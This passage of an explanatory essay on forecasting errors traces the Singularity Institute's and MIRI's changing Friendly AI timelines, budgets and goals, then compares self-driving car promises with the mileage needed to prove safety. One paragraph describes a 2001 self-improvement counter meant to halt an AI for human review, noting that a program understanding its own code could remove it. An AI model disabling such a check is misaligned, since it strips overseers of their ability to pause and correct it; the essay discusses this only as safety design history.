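| Flare stable enough for AI work | 1 to 2 years |
| Aicore One does something impressive | 2 to 3 years |
| Aicore One ready for businesses | 1 more year |
| A substantial number of users | No sooner than 4 years |
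| All the remaining work, up to a seed AI | 6 more years |

He warned that all these times were "wild guesses", more likely to stretch than to shrink, and that nobody can estimate development times in true research. The plan has fourteen stages, and he gave detailed times only for the first version of Flare and for Aicore One. He called any schedule beyond those two "pointless and unrealistic". He got the six years for everything else, including the hardest part, by subtracting four from a ten-year limit.

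This was an inside view, built up from the project's own steps. Yudkowsky considered the history of AI but set nearly all of it aside. He argued that only one earlier program, Eurisko, had been a real attempt at a mind, and that it "did pretty well", so there was no long record of failure to worry about. His reference class was therefore a single program. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had found useful new rules of thumb in areas from games to chip design, but Lenat had left it for Cyc after concluding that such programs needed common sense first.

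Yudkowsky built some slack into the plan by assuming that people would work at about half their maximum effort, so they would have a reserve when problems came up. That margin helps with exhaustion and ordinary setbacks, but not with a design that doesn't work. He thought his existing ideas were enough for a seed AI, though he expected to laugh at them in five years.

### What the money would buy

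The plan sets out four levels of funding. Yudkowsky said even the orders of magnitude of these amounts were guesses. A dollar then was worth nearly two 2026 dollars.

| Funding | What it would pay for | What he expected from it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up a nonprofit | The right to apply for grants |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | Two full-time developers, one on Flare and one on Aicore | The first few years of the schedule |
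| About $10 million | Development teams, writers and a paid advocate | As much progress on Flare and Aicore as needed, "given indefinite time" |
| About $100 million to $1 billion, or more | AI research with no shortage of money | The Institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity" |

Yudkowsky was almost certain that the plan would succeed overall, but he wrote only that the Institute "may even" meet the 2010 deadline. Quoting the date together with the near-certainty makes the plan sound bolder than it was.

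He did not say whether these were yearly budgets or totals. He compared the second level to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit that had spent $404,000 in 1997, which suggests he meant yearly budgets. If so, ten years at the top level would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If he meant totals, the cost could be as low as $100 million, so the estimate covers a hundredfold range and is of little use to a funder.

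Yudkowsky also quoted a half-joking estimate by John McCarthy, the Dartmouth organiser, that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped to finish the job with 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one person with the vision of the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, a role he intended to fill himself. The Manhattan Project cost about $20 billion in 2000 dollars, so 0.3 of it is about $6 billion.

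To get started, he thought he needed around $100,000, with $300,000 available to keep two developers going for three years.

### Where 2010 came from

Yudkowsky took the 2010 deadline from a forecast about nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He feared that armies could use it to make weapons capable of killing everyone, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first so that it could prevent this.

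To see whether that was possible, he estimated when each technology would arrive if the world went on at its current pace. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and put AI at 2020. AI would therefore come ten years too late unless someone sped it up. He thought this was feasible because AI research was easy to invest in and accelerate. Copying human minds into computers, which he put at 2040, was too far off to arrive before nanotechnology.

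Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" for completing the project but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, and that 2005 would be better. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, his message announcing the plan on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) also made the target conditional on getting started soon.

His forecasts from the same period had later dates. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1996 essay in which he calculated a date of 2021, mostly from trends in computer hardware. In early 1999 he told a mailing list that 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to pass human ability, and that 2006 was the most optimistic date for his own project. In the same message he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving that long.

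### From an industry to one small team

When the Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan in which he wrote that much of it was obsolete. He thought an AI industry might be unnecessary, and instead of using an open-source method, the Institute would have a private research team design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. If it proved harder than expected, the Institute could fall back on the old plan.

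This estimate was much lower than the one he gave seven months earlier, when he wrote that a private effort probably wouldn't be fast enough and that "it'll take an industry".

By October 2000 the Institute had put a forecast on its website. Its best guess was that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was only a guess, as always with basic research, and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range at both ends until the event seemed unlikely to fall outside it.

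The target year of 2010 had thus become part of the forecast. In January it was a deadline that the project would probably miss, and by October it was one of the two most likely dates. The only progress Yudkowsky cited in between was a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his essay on how to design a seed AI. Nobody had built or tested any part of the design. A better design on paper is some reason to expect faster work, but a weak reason to move a research forecast by several years, especially when the design's author is the one judging it.

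### Benevolence becomes a design task

Yudkowsky was in a hurry when he wrote the first plan, and he gave little attention to the finished AI's goals. He wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," about the kind of Singularity people got. He most feared that the Institute's board would lose its nerve at the last moment and demand built-in rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought the engineers who understood the AI best should decide how to program it, because they were unlikely to do anything obviously suicidal.

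As a precaution, the plan called for safer goal systems in two of the later versions of Aicore, in case one of them unexpectedly began improving itself rapidly. But Yudkowsky assigned no staff, money or time to this work. At the time he was inclined to believe in an objective morality that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover for itself, so he thought programmers mainly had to avoid interfering.

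By June 2001, Yudkowsky had changed his position and no longer relied on objective morality, though he would have welcomed it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a text of nearly 300 pages, treated benevolence as something that programmers would have to design. The AI was to treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence about its proper goals, so that it would accept corrections instead of defending its original goals.

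One of Yudkowsky's simpler safeguards was a counter that tracked a program's improvements to itself and reset whenever the programmers checked the system. For example, a program that normally made about 1,000 small improvements a day would stop trying to improve and call in the programmers if it reached 50,000 unchecked improvements. If the count still reached 51,000, the program would save its state and shut down. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift, because a program that understood its own code could remove the counter. More advanced systems would need to agree with the reason for slowing down.

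He also predicted that even a project racing for the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, or at most about 9% of the total. He reasoned that the special structure Friendliness required was small compared with everything else a general intelligence needs. Once that structure was in place, teaching the AI what was friendly would be much like teaching it anything else.

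The estimate covers programming hours, not the difficulty of the ideas. Yudkowsky allowed that Friendliness might take great depth of understanding, even compared with the rest of the work. But he thought that building an AI at all on the computers of 2001 took more genius than making it friendly.

His one exception was that Friendliness could take up most of the programmers' effort if computing power became so plentiful that people could produce an AI by directed evolution, in which programs are tried out and selected automatically. Training a large language model is also a kind of automatic search that takes enormous amounts of computation, so today's developers are closer to the exception than to the case his estimate covered.

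### What the Institute delivered

In 2001 the Institute published a short introduction to Friendly AI in early May, a book-length theory called *General Intelligence and Seed AI* later that month, and *Creating Friendly AI* in June. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions that the Institute had one available expert on Friendliness, Yudkowsky himself, and that he would lead the research "when coding begins on our own AI effort".

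Flare, the easiest and most conventional stage of the plan, started late. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported in July that the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin would lead it. Flare was meant to store programs and their data in XML, a format for labelled text, so that anyone could attach new notes to any part without breaking the rest. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) predicted that programmers would use the language to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language".

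At the launch, though, Flare was still "a proposal" (Singularity Institute, 2001). The specification was unfinished, and the Institute hoped to begin coding in late August. In January 2000, Yudkowsky had thought he could write up the design in about a month. Eighteen months later it was not final, but he had spent much of that time on AI theory, so the delay doesn't prove that the design itself was slow work. The Institute shelved Flare less than a year after the launch. Its staff had decided that inventing a new language for AI only reflected how little they understood the underlying theory.

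Yudkowsky's milestones for the AI itself had meanwhile become much smaller. In the plan of 2000, the early milestones had been pieces of free software that outside programmers and businesses could use. In an August message, *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the new ones without dates. The parts would first work separately, then together to produce a single thought that the programmers had arranged in advance. Later the program would form the concept "three billiard balls", then "three", and eventually "number". He guessed that it might learn to play noughts and crosses somewhere along the way. He said he had left out quite a few things that had to happen before the first two milestones.

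After working on the theory for longer, Yudkowsky could name many more of the steps, and the list kept growing. A correspondent suggested that the team could finish a high-level design and then divide it among programmers. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky (2001) answered that everyone on the team would need continuous creativity, and that "the problem will expand as we try to solve it".

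### The change of mind in late 2002

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008) explains why Yudkowsky dropped the idea of starting to code soon. In late 2002, he looked back at his AI proposals from 1997 and concluded that such a program would have killed everyone, so far as the proposals were clear enough to imply anything. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code.

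He gives two reasons for not having stopped in 2001, when he was already writing about Friendly AI. The first was status. People who wanted to build general AI respected those who had a program or said they could write one once they had funding, and someone who admitted to not knowing how had no recognised place among them. The second, which he thinks mattered more, was that he did not feel that failure could really happen. He had acknowledged the risk of a fundamental mistake and argued carefully for accepting it, but he had never pictured the mistake killing people.

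Yudkowsky wrote this memoir six years after the event, when he was teaching readers to recognise their own errors, so he may have made the story neater than it was. But the main fact, that the Institute did not go on to build a seed AI, is easy to check. Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, questioned the decision to stop in a comment under the essay. He argued that someone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. He also expected that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious group was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that getting there sooner was pointless unless the group knew that its plan led to a good outcome.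 Both arguments can be right, because a cautious group may lose the race and would still gain nothing by winning with a design that kills its members.

### Scoring the plan

By December 2026 nobody had built a seed AI of the kind that Yudkowsky described, so the ratios below are lower bounds.

| Statement | Kind | Years allowed | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000: seed AI by 2010 | Target | 10 | At least 2.7 |
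| January 2000: AI in 2020 at the current pace | Forecast | 20 | At least 1.3 |
| January 2000: even chance of nanotechnology by 2010 | Forecast | 10 | At least 2.7 |
| October 2000: the Institute's AI, probably 2008 or 2010 | Conditional forecast | 8 to 10 | At least 2.6 to 3.3 |
| October 2000: the same, 2020 at the latest | Conditional forecast | 20 | At least 1.3 |

Yudkowsky missed his 2010 target, as he had said he probably would. The Institute never had anything close to the $100 million or more that he thought would make success certain, so the failure is weak evidence against his claim about what that much money could achieve. The ten-year limit that determined the whole schedule also turned out to be unnecessary, because the nanotechnology he feared still does not exist.

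The October 2000 forecast deserves a harsher judgement. It was the Institute's best guess about its own work, and the outcome fell outside even the widened range. The forecast depended on funding, which partly excuses the miss, but it specified no amount, so almost any budget could have been called too small afterwards. American fusion planners did better in 1976 by giving a separate date for each level of spending.

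More money would probably not have rescued the forecast, because by Yudkowsky's own account the Institute had no design in 2002 that was safe to build. Hiring programmers with ten million dollars would only have sped up work on the wrong program. The goal had also grown, as the Oxford dictionary's did, because a seed AI that has to be benevolent is harder to make than one that only has to be intelligent. Yudkowsky made no allowance for that extra difficulty in 2000, and in 2001 he allowed less than a tenth of the work for it.

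His best forecast was for AI research in general. The 2020 date was too early, but AI systems now write much of the code for their successors, and the forecast may yet prove wrong by less than a factor of two. Some of that accuracy was luck, since the progress came from large neural networks, an approach quite unlike his. Still, he was much more accurate about how fast the whole field would move than about how fast his own team would, as one would expect from the planning fallacy.

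## How Friendly AI estimates changed after 2002

After their first plan collapsed, the staff of the Singularity Institute became much more reluctant to name a year for the finished AI. They still published other estimates, such as how many people could do the work, how long they would need to train and what a project would cost each year. These estimates mostly grew, while the goal changed several times. The Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

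| Date | People | Money | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | Two confirmed members of a development team | A $10,000 appeal | Build the first general AI, and make it Friendly |
| February 2011 | Four salaried staff named, plus paid fellows | About $500,000 a year | Prepare for a later project to build Friendly AI |
| 2012 | No full team yet | Under $1 million a year | Find or train people able to join such a team |
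| 2017 to 2020 | Mathematicians and newly hired engineers | Grants of several million dollars | Find a basis for a limited, safe AI |
| January 2024 | Policy and communications staff as well as researchers | Not in the strategy | An international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI |

### Two programmers and a $10,000 appeal

In 2004 the Institute thought it was nearly ready to assemble a team. Emerson (2004) reported in *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, that the theoretical framework for the AI was "close to completion", though the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The Institute wanted the very best people it could find who knew both software engineering and cognitive science. The bulletin did not include estimates of how many people the Institute needed or how long they would take.

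The Institute would not start a project that might threaten human survival until someone had proved that the result would be good for humanity. The rule was sensible, but it made the whole schedule depend on the Friendliness theory, the part of the work that nobody knew how to estimate.

The $10,000 was to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary while he continued working on that theory. Donations listed for March and April 2004 came to about $9,000. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the Institute's tax filings, shows that the Institute ended 2004 with about $32,000. Very little work went into Friendly AI in these years, so the slow progress is weak evidence about how hard the problem was.

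Some people in the same circle doubted that a bigger team would help much. Corwin (2005), in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, quotes Michael Wilson, who was sceptical of "a large implementation team" and accepted that a single theorist might do the job by building on earlier work and studying past failures. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had thought that building seed AI would take an industry.

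### Ten years to train a researcher

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI researcher needs about ten years of training, so a sudden increase in funding would not produce sudden progress. If an alarmed government offered a billion dollars, it could hire the few researchers who were already trained, but everyone else it hired would be a beginner. The experts would have to stop work to teach them, as in Brooks's example of the late software project.

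If the ten-year figure is right, when people start training matters more than the size of the eventual budget. The figure is uncertain because in 2008 there were hardly any Friendly AI researchers whose training anyone could have timed.

The Institute's position in 2011 fits the argument. That February, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked the Institute's staff whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity. They had no immediate plans to expand. They expected a project to build Friendly AI to cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the right groundwork and the right team. They did not say how many years it would take, so nobody could work out the total cost.

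Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's donors, also said that the Institute seemed to have enough money for its current work, though he wanted it to look for ways to expand the search for answers. His comments appear in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of a phone call.

In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Institute said it would use an extra $500,000 a year to hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme for talented students, and fund prizes, workshops and visits by professors. Yudkowsky was to return to Friendly AI research after finishing his books on rationality. The plan's first research task was to clarify what the open problems were, so the institute had little basis for estimating how long it would take to solve them.

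Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what people expected that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. If he was right, even a good estimate of the Institute's planned work would not have been an estimate of the work needed to make AI safe.

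### A team that might not exist

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, wrote that members of such a team would need to be about as good at mathematics as International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. They would also need to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and so committed to reducing AI risk that a hedge fund could not hire them away. He thought the number of such people on Earth "may be very close to 0".

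The Institute would therefore have to create them. It would find people with the mathematical ability, teach them about AI risk and rationality, and give the few who became deeply committed a three-month trial. Muehlhauser did not think it obvious that the Institute should host the final team, but he argued that a stronger organisation and more able recruits would be useful either way.

A commenter pointed out that people whose latest achievement was an Olympiad medal would need at least five to ten more years before they could do basic research. By that estimate, a school-leaver recruited in 2012 would have been ready between 2017 and 2022. This roughly matches Yudkowsky's figure and excludes the time needed to solve any research problems.

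Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had criticised the Institute's strategy since 2004, noticed that the plan seemed to include only one philosopher, Yudkowsky, among the mathematicians. He asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes. He wrote that if the Institute could not find a second philosopher of the same quality, that was reason enough not to build the team.

A year later, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he turned this into an outside view, using past attempts to solve philosophical problems as the reference class. Philosophers have argued over many of these problems for centuries without agreeing. He concluded that a future team would be very unlikely to have complete and correct solutions to a whole range of them, and asked what inside-view evidence could overcome that. His reference class is fair if Friendly AI requires complete answers to these problems, but much less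 relevant if a safe AI can leave them open.

### The turn to mathematics

In 2013, MIRI narrowed its work to the mathematics of Friendly AI, after handing rationality training and its annual conference to other organisations. One problem it studied was how a program that rewrites its own code could verify that it would keep the same goals.

MIRI explained its reasons that October in a discussion with Karnofsky, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem by itself, "so our mission: just go do it". He planned to gather people who could list all the theoretical problems in the way, then find the money to pay them. Muehlhauser added that MIRI had spent most of its history on other work, including strategic research and community-building. Counting all thirteen years since its founding would therefore greatly overstate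 how long anyone had worked on the technical problem.

Much of the estimated workload came from Yudkowsky's assumption that developers would have to design an AI for safety from the start. He had little hope of handing results to another project thirty years later. Steinhardt was less convinced. He thought that more technical safety research would let people add safety later in a system's development, and he doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills. Amodei was sceptical that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained parts, such as a vision system, whose workings nobody fully understood.

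Yudkowsky was willing to use many such parts, but he was scared of a system that generated random changes to its own behaviour, kept whatever worked in simulation and could also modify itself. He said people could perhaps get something useful out of one "with an additional 50 years of research". This was an offhand remark rather than a forecast, but it shows how strongly his estimate depended on the kind of AI that other people built.

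### The 2017 programme

Yudkowsky had earlier hoped that the first powerful AI would be a Friendly AI that would look after humanity's long-term future. By 2017 MIRI had a smaller target, and wanted someone to build an AI with only the abilities needed to end the immediate danger from other AI projects, to give people time to settle the harder questions. It also started a new research programme and hired software engineers to test ideas in code.

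Developers train neural networks by adjusting huge numbers of internal values, a little at a time, to reduce errors. The resulting programs work, but even their makers find them hard to understand. MIRI's researchers looked for a different foundation that would make an AI's reasoning transparent from the beginning. In 2018 they decided to keep most new results private by default, partly because they feared that a better understanding of AI would also help people build dangerous systems.

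MIRI had more money than ever. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, granted it $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. The second grant alone averaged $3.85 million a year, about what the Institute had said in 2011 a project to build Friendly AI might cost.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, reported that the programme, which had lasted about three years, had made limited progress. He wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. A shortage of money does not explain this result well, but the 2011 estimate had also assumed that the groundwork would be ready, and it was not.

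In its January 2024 strategy, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would still support some alignment research, but it had become more pessimistic about that research succeeding in time unless governments delayed such AI.

### Whether the plan was a mistake from the start

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) argues that MIRI's plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI, which it still held around 2013, was bad even given what people knew then and even if alignment had been technically easy. Dai therefore rejects the defence that MIRI's supporters could offer, that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy.

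He gives five reasons. MIRI would have built its own disputed theory of ethics into the AI. A small team could easily have missed hidden dangers. Success would have given a few people enormous power. Most of the world would not have agreed to this. And the plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

The point about hidden dangers matters most for effort estimates, because researchers must check a solution as well as find one. Wei Dai compares the problem to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs that others found, years later, to rely on false assumptions. He would be more comfortable if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined a design for years or decades. MIRI could not have arranged such a review because it wanted to work quickly and in secret. A careful small team would never have felt sure enough to switch its AI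 on, which would have made the plan pointless, and a team that switched it on anyway would have been reckless.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that listing the plan's faults is not enough, because its supporters already thought it was very bad but better than the alternatives. Another reply argued that any project to build superhuman AI would share most of these faults, and that a large international one would probably do no better.

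Wei Dai preferred to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, who could then work on the problem. This would have been slow, since a child born in 2013 would turn 18 in 2031 and, after ten years of training, be ready in about 2041. One critic expected extra geniuses to speed up dangerous AI research as well as safety research, and thought existing geniuses had done more to advance the dangerous kind.

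Oliver Habryka, who had spent time with MIRI researchers for about a decade, questioned whether building the AI itself was ever MIRI's main plan. In his experience, they mostly tried to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. For the earlier years, the record better supports Wei Dai's view. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us".

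In 2004 Wei Dai was already urging the Institute to spend more on warning people about unsafe AI and on studying ways to raise human intelligence, so his case is not only hindsight. But Habryka pointed to another old prediction that did well, from Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Institute, who had expected a good team to stop if it could not show that its design was safe. MIRI did stop, although it never had a finished design and so never faced the harder decision of whether to use one.

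### Learning, discouragement or a changed goal

Much of the increase up to 2004 is explained by a changed goal, since the Institute had added a proof of benevolence to a plan that originally required only intelligence. A changed goal does not explain why MIRI's leaders later became more pessimistic, even though MIRI had adopted a goal that should have needed less work. Around 2017 it dropped its plan for an AI that would look after humanity's future in favor of a much more limited AI.

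Yudkowsky and his colleagues also learned during this period. Yudkowsky admits in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that before late 2002 he "hadn't been updating" on his own mistakes. By 2013 he and his colleagues could state specific mathematical problems, and by 2020 they had tried an approach and found that it fell short. Any estimate will grow somewhat while a project is unfinished, because each year that passes rules out another early finish. But when nearly every revision is upward, a forecaster should suspect that the current estimate is also too low.

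Discouragement is harder to measure. The 2020 statement was about MIRI's own line of research, and the failure of one approach is only modest evidence about the others. The 2024 strategy compares the time alignment needs with the time left before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers who agree that alignment will take twenty years can be hopeful if they expect to have thirty, but not if they expect to have ten. AI advanced very quickly between 2020 and 2024, so MIRI could have lost hope without raising its estimate of the work. MIRI kept most results of the 2017 programme private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much its researchers learned about alignment in general rather than just about the designs they tried.

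## Self-driving cars and the cost of rare failures

Unlike MIRI's researchers, developers of self-driving cars had working systems when they estimated how much work remained. They had working vehicles by 2005, and within five years those vehicles could drive a hundred miles on public roads without help. The developers still misjudged the remaining work by years, because building a car that needs no driver takes much more work than building one that drives well nearly all the time. Their promises are easier to evaluate than those about fusion or general AI, since driverless taxis now operate in several cities.

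### From desert races to dated promises

In October 2000 Congress set a target of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. To encourage the research, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, organised races for driverless vehicles. The first, in March 2004, followed a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered 7.3 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007 DARPA held a race in traffic on the streets of a closed air base, and six of the eleven finalists completed it.

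Google hired leading members of the winning teams and began its own project in 2009. By late 2010 its cars had driven ten routes of 100 miles each without a person taking over. Google, and then much of the car industry, soon began promising self-driving cars by specific dates.

| Date | Promise | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Driverless taxis open to the public near Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.6 |
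| August 2013, Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | None on sale | At least 1.8 |
| December 2015, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Owners must still supervise their cars | At least 5.5 |
| August 2016, Ford | Mass-produced taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford closed the project in 2022 | None, because Ford gave up |
| September 2016, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Still a small minority | At least 2.0 |
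| November 2017, General Motors | Large-scale driverless taxi service in 2019 | First paid rides in June 2022, never on a large scale | 2.2 for the first paid rides |
| March 2018, Waymo | Up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars by about 2022 | Fewer than 4,500 cars of all types in November 2026 | At least 1.8 |
| April 2019, Tesla | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | A small fleet in a few cities | At least 4.5 |

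Many of these statements were also pitches. Tesla was selling a "Full Self-Driving" option in advance, and the older carmakers wanted investors to see them as technology companies. But the companies spent heavily on developing the cars, so at least some of their executives probably believed the dates. Ford's chief executive admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive.

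Most of the promised dates fell between 2017 and 2021. No carmaker yet sells a car that can drive itself wherever a person could, so the broadest promises are already five to nine years late, and some will probably end up more than a decade late. Google's narrower promise came true about three years late.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was offering rides with nobody at the wheel in 15 American metropolitan areas. California's regulator publishes ride counts, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates that the company gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. There is no official national total, but *4 Million Trips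 Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives a rough estimate equivalent to more than 900,000 rides a week.

Waymo also publishes its crash record, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. About 3 of Waymo's crashes seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo makes the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison leaves out freeways, and its average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

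Waymo has done less well on freeways. It began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025, stopped in the spring of 2026 after its cars entered closed construction zones, and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, as Miller (2026) reported in June in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. It returned to freeways at the end of July. On 11 November, California banned Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered another construction closure, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere.

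Tesla's service is much smaller. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in each car to monitor the driving, and the company started removing these monitors in January 2026. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla's cars had driven a million miles without monitors by early September, as *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported. Waymo's cars cover that distance in about two days. In November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides without a monitor, according to IT之家 (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*.

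Tesla has not delivered what it promised private owners in 2019. The promise assumed that cars Tesla was already building would need only new software to become taxis. In early December 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the chip in about 4 million older Teslas has a hardware fault. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* reports that the fault leaves the chip with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, instead of the roughly one third Tesla had planned on. Tesla also plans to sell the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, but *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that buyers could not yet use it.

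In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state thought the company had withheld video of the crash. General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

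### What a successful demonstration leaves out

Pulling over after a collision is usually the right thing to do. It was disastrous in San Francisco because someone was under the car, a situation so rare that a demonstration drive would almost never include it.

The 2005 desert race shows how little a demonstration can prove about rare failures. Suppose a vehicle has a fixed chance F of failing in each mile, independently of other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. If F is so high that this chance is below 5%, then n miles without a failure are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

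n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when F is small, ln(1 − F) is about −F. After n miles without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Finishing the 132-mile race showed only that a car failed less often than about once every 44 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, which is some 12,000 times as far, and the race course had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Google's ten routes are weaker evidence than their 1,000 miles suggest, because the team could retry a route until the car completed it.

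The races proved that computers could steer through difficult terrain, which many people had doubted after 2004. The mistake was using the speed of progress from 7 miles to 132 to predict how soon cars would reach hundreds of thousands of miles.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles.

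That would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Proving they were better takes much longer if the difference is small. For cars that kill 20% fewer people per mile, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. For cars that are 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles. Less serious events are easier to measure because they are more common. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

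Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver by the time of its accident. Even with no deaths, those miles would have shown only that the cars killed fewer than 60 people per 100 million miles, a limit 55 times the human rate. Tesla's first million unmonitored miles provide almost no information about deaths, and too little about injuries for a comparison with human drivers.

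Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars, and this has held up. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 but did not report its first million driverless miles until February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). When it decided to launch, it had to rely on simulations, closed tracks and tests with safety drivers. In one of its own studies, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

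After release, though, evidence accumulated much faster than the 12.5-year figure suggests. Waymo reported in an earlier safety update that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months. Its reduction in injuries is also far greater than 20%, so it is much easier to detect. The effect on deaths is still unknown. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, but Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison.

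Some reliability researchers think that Kalra and Paddock should have asked how much test miles add to earlier evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of them argues that nobody would build a car without taking precautions, so a tester always knows something about its safety beforehand. Suppose a car is either a tenth as deadly as a human driver or three times as deadly, and it drives 50 million miles without killing anyone. Someone who started 50% confident that it was the safer kind should now be 83% confident, and someone who started at 90% should be at about 98%. Road testing is therefore more useful when there is already good evidence from engineering, but the result depends heavily on how good that evidence was.

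### The cost of each extra nine

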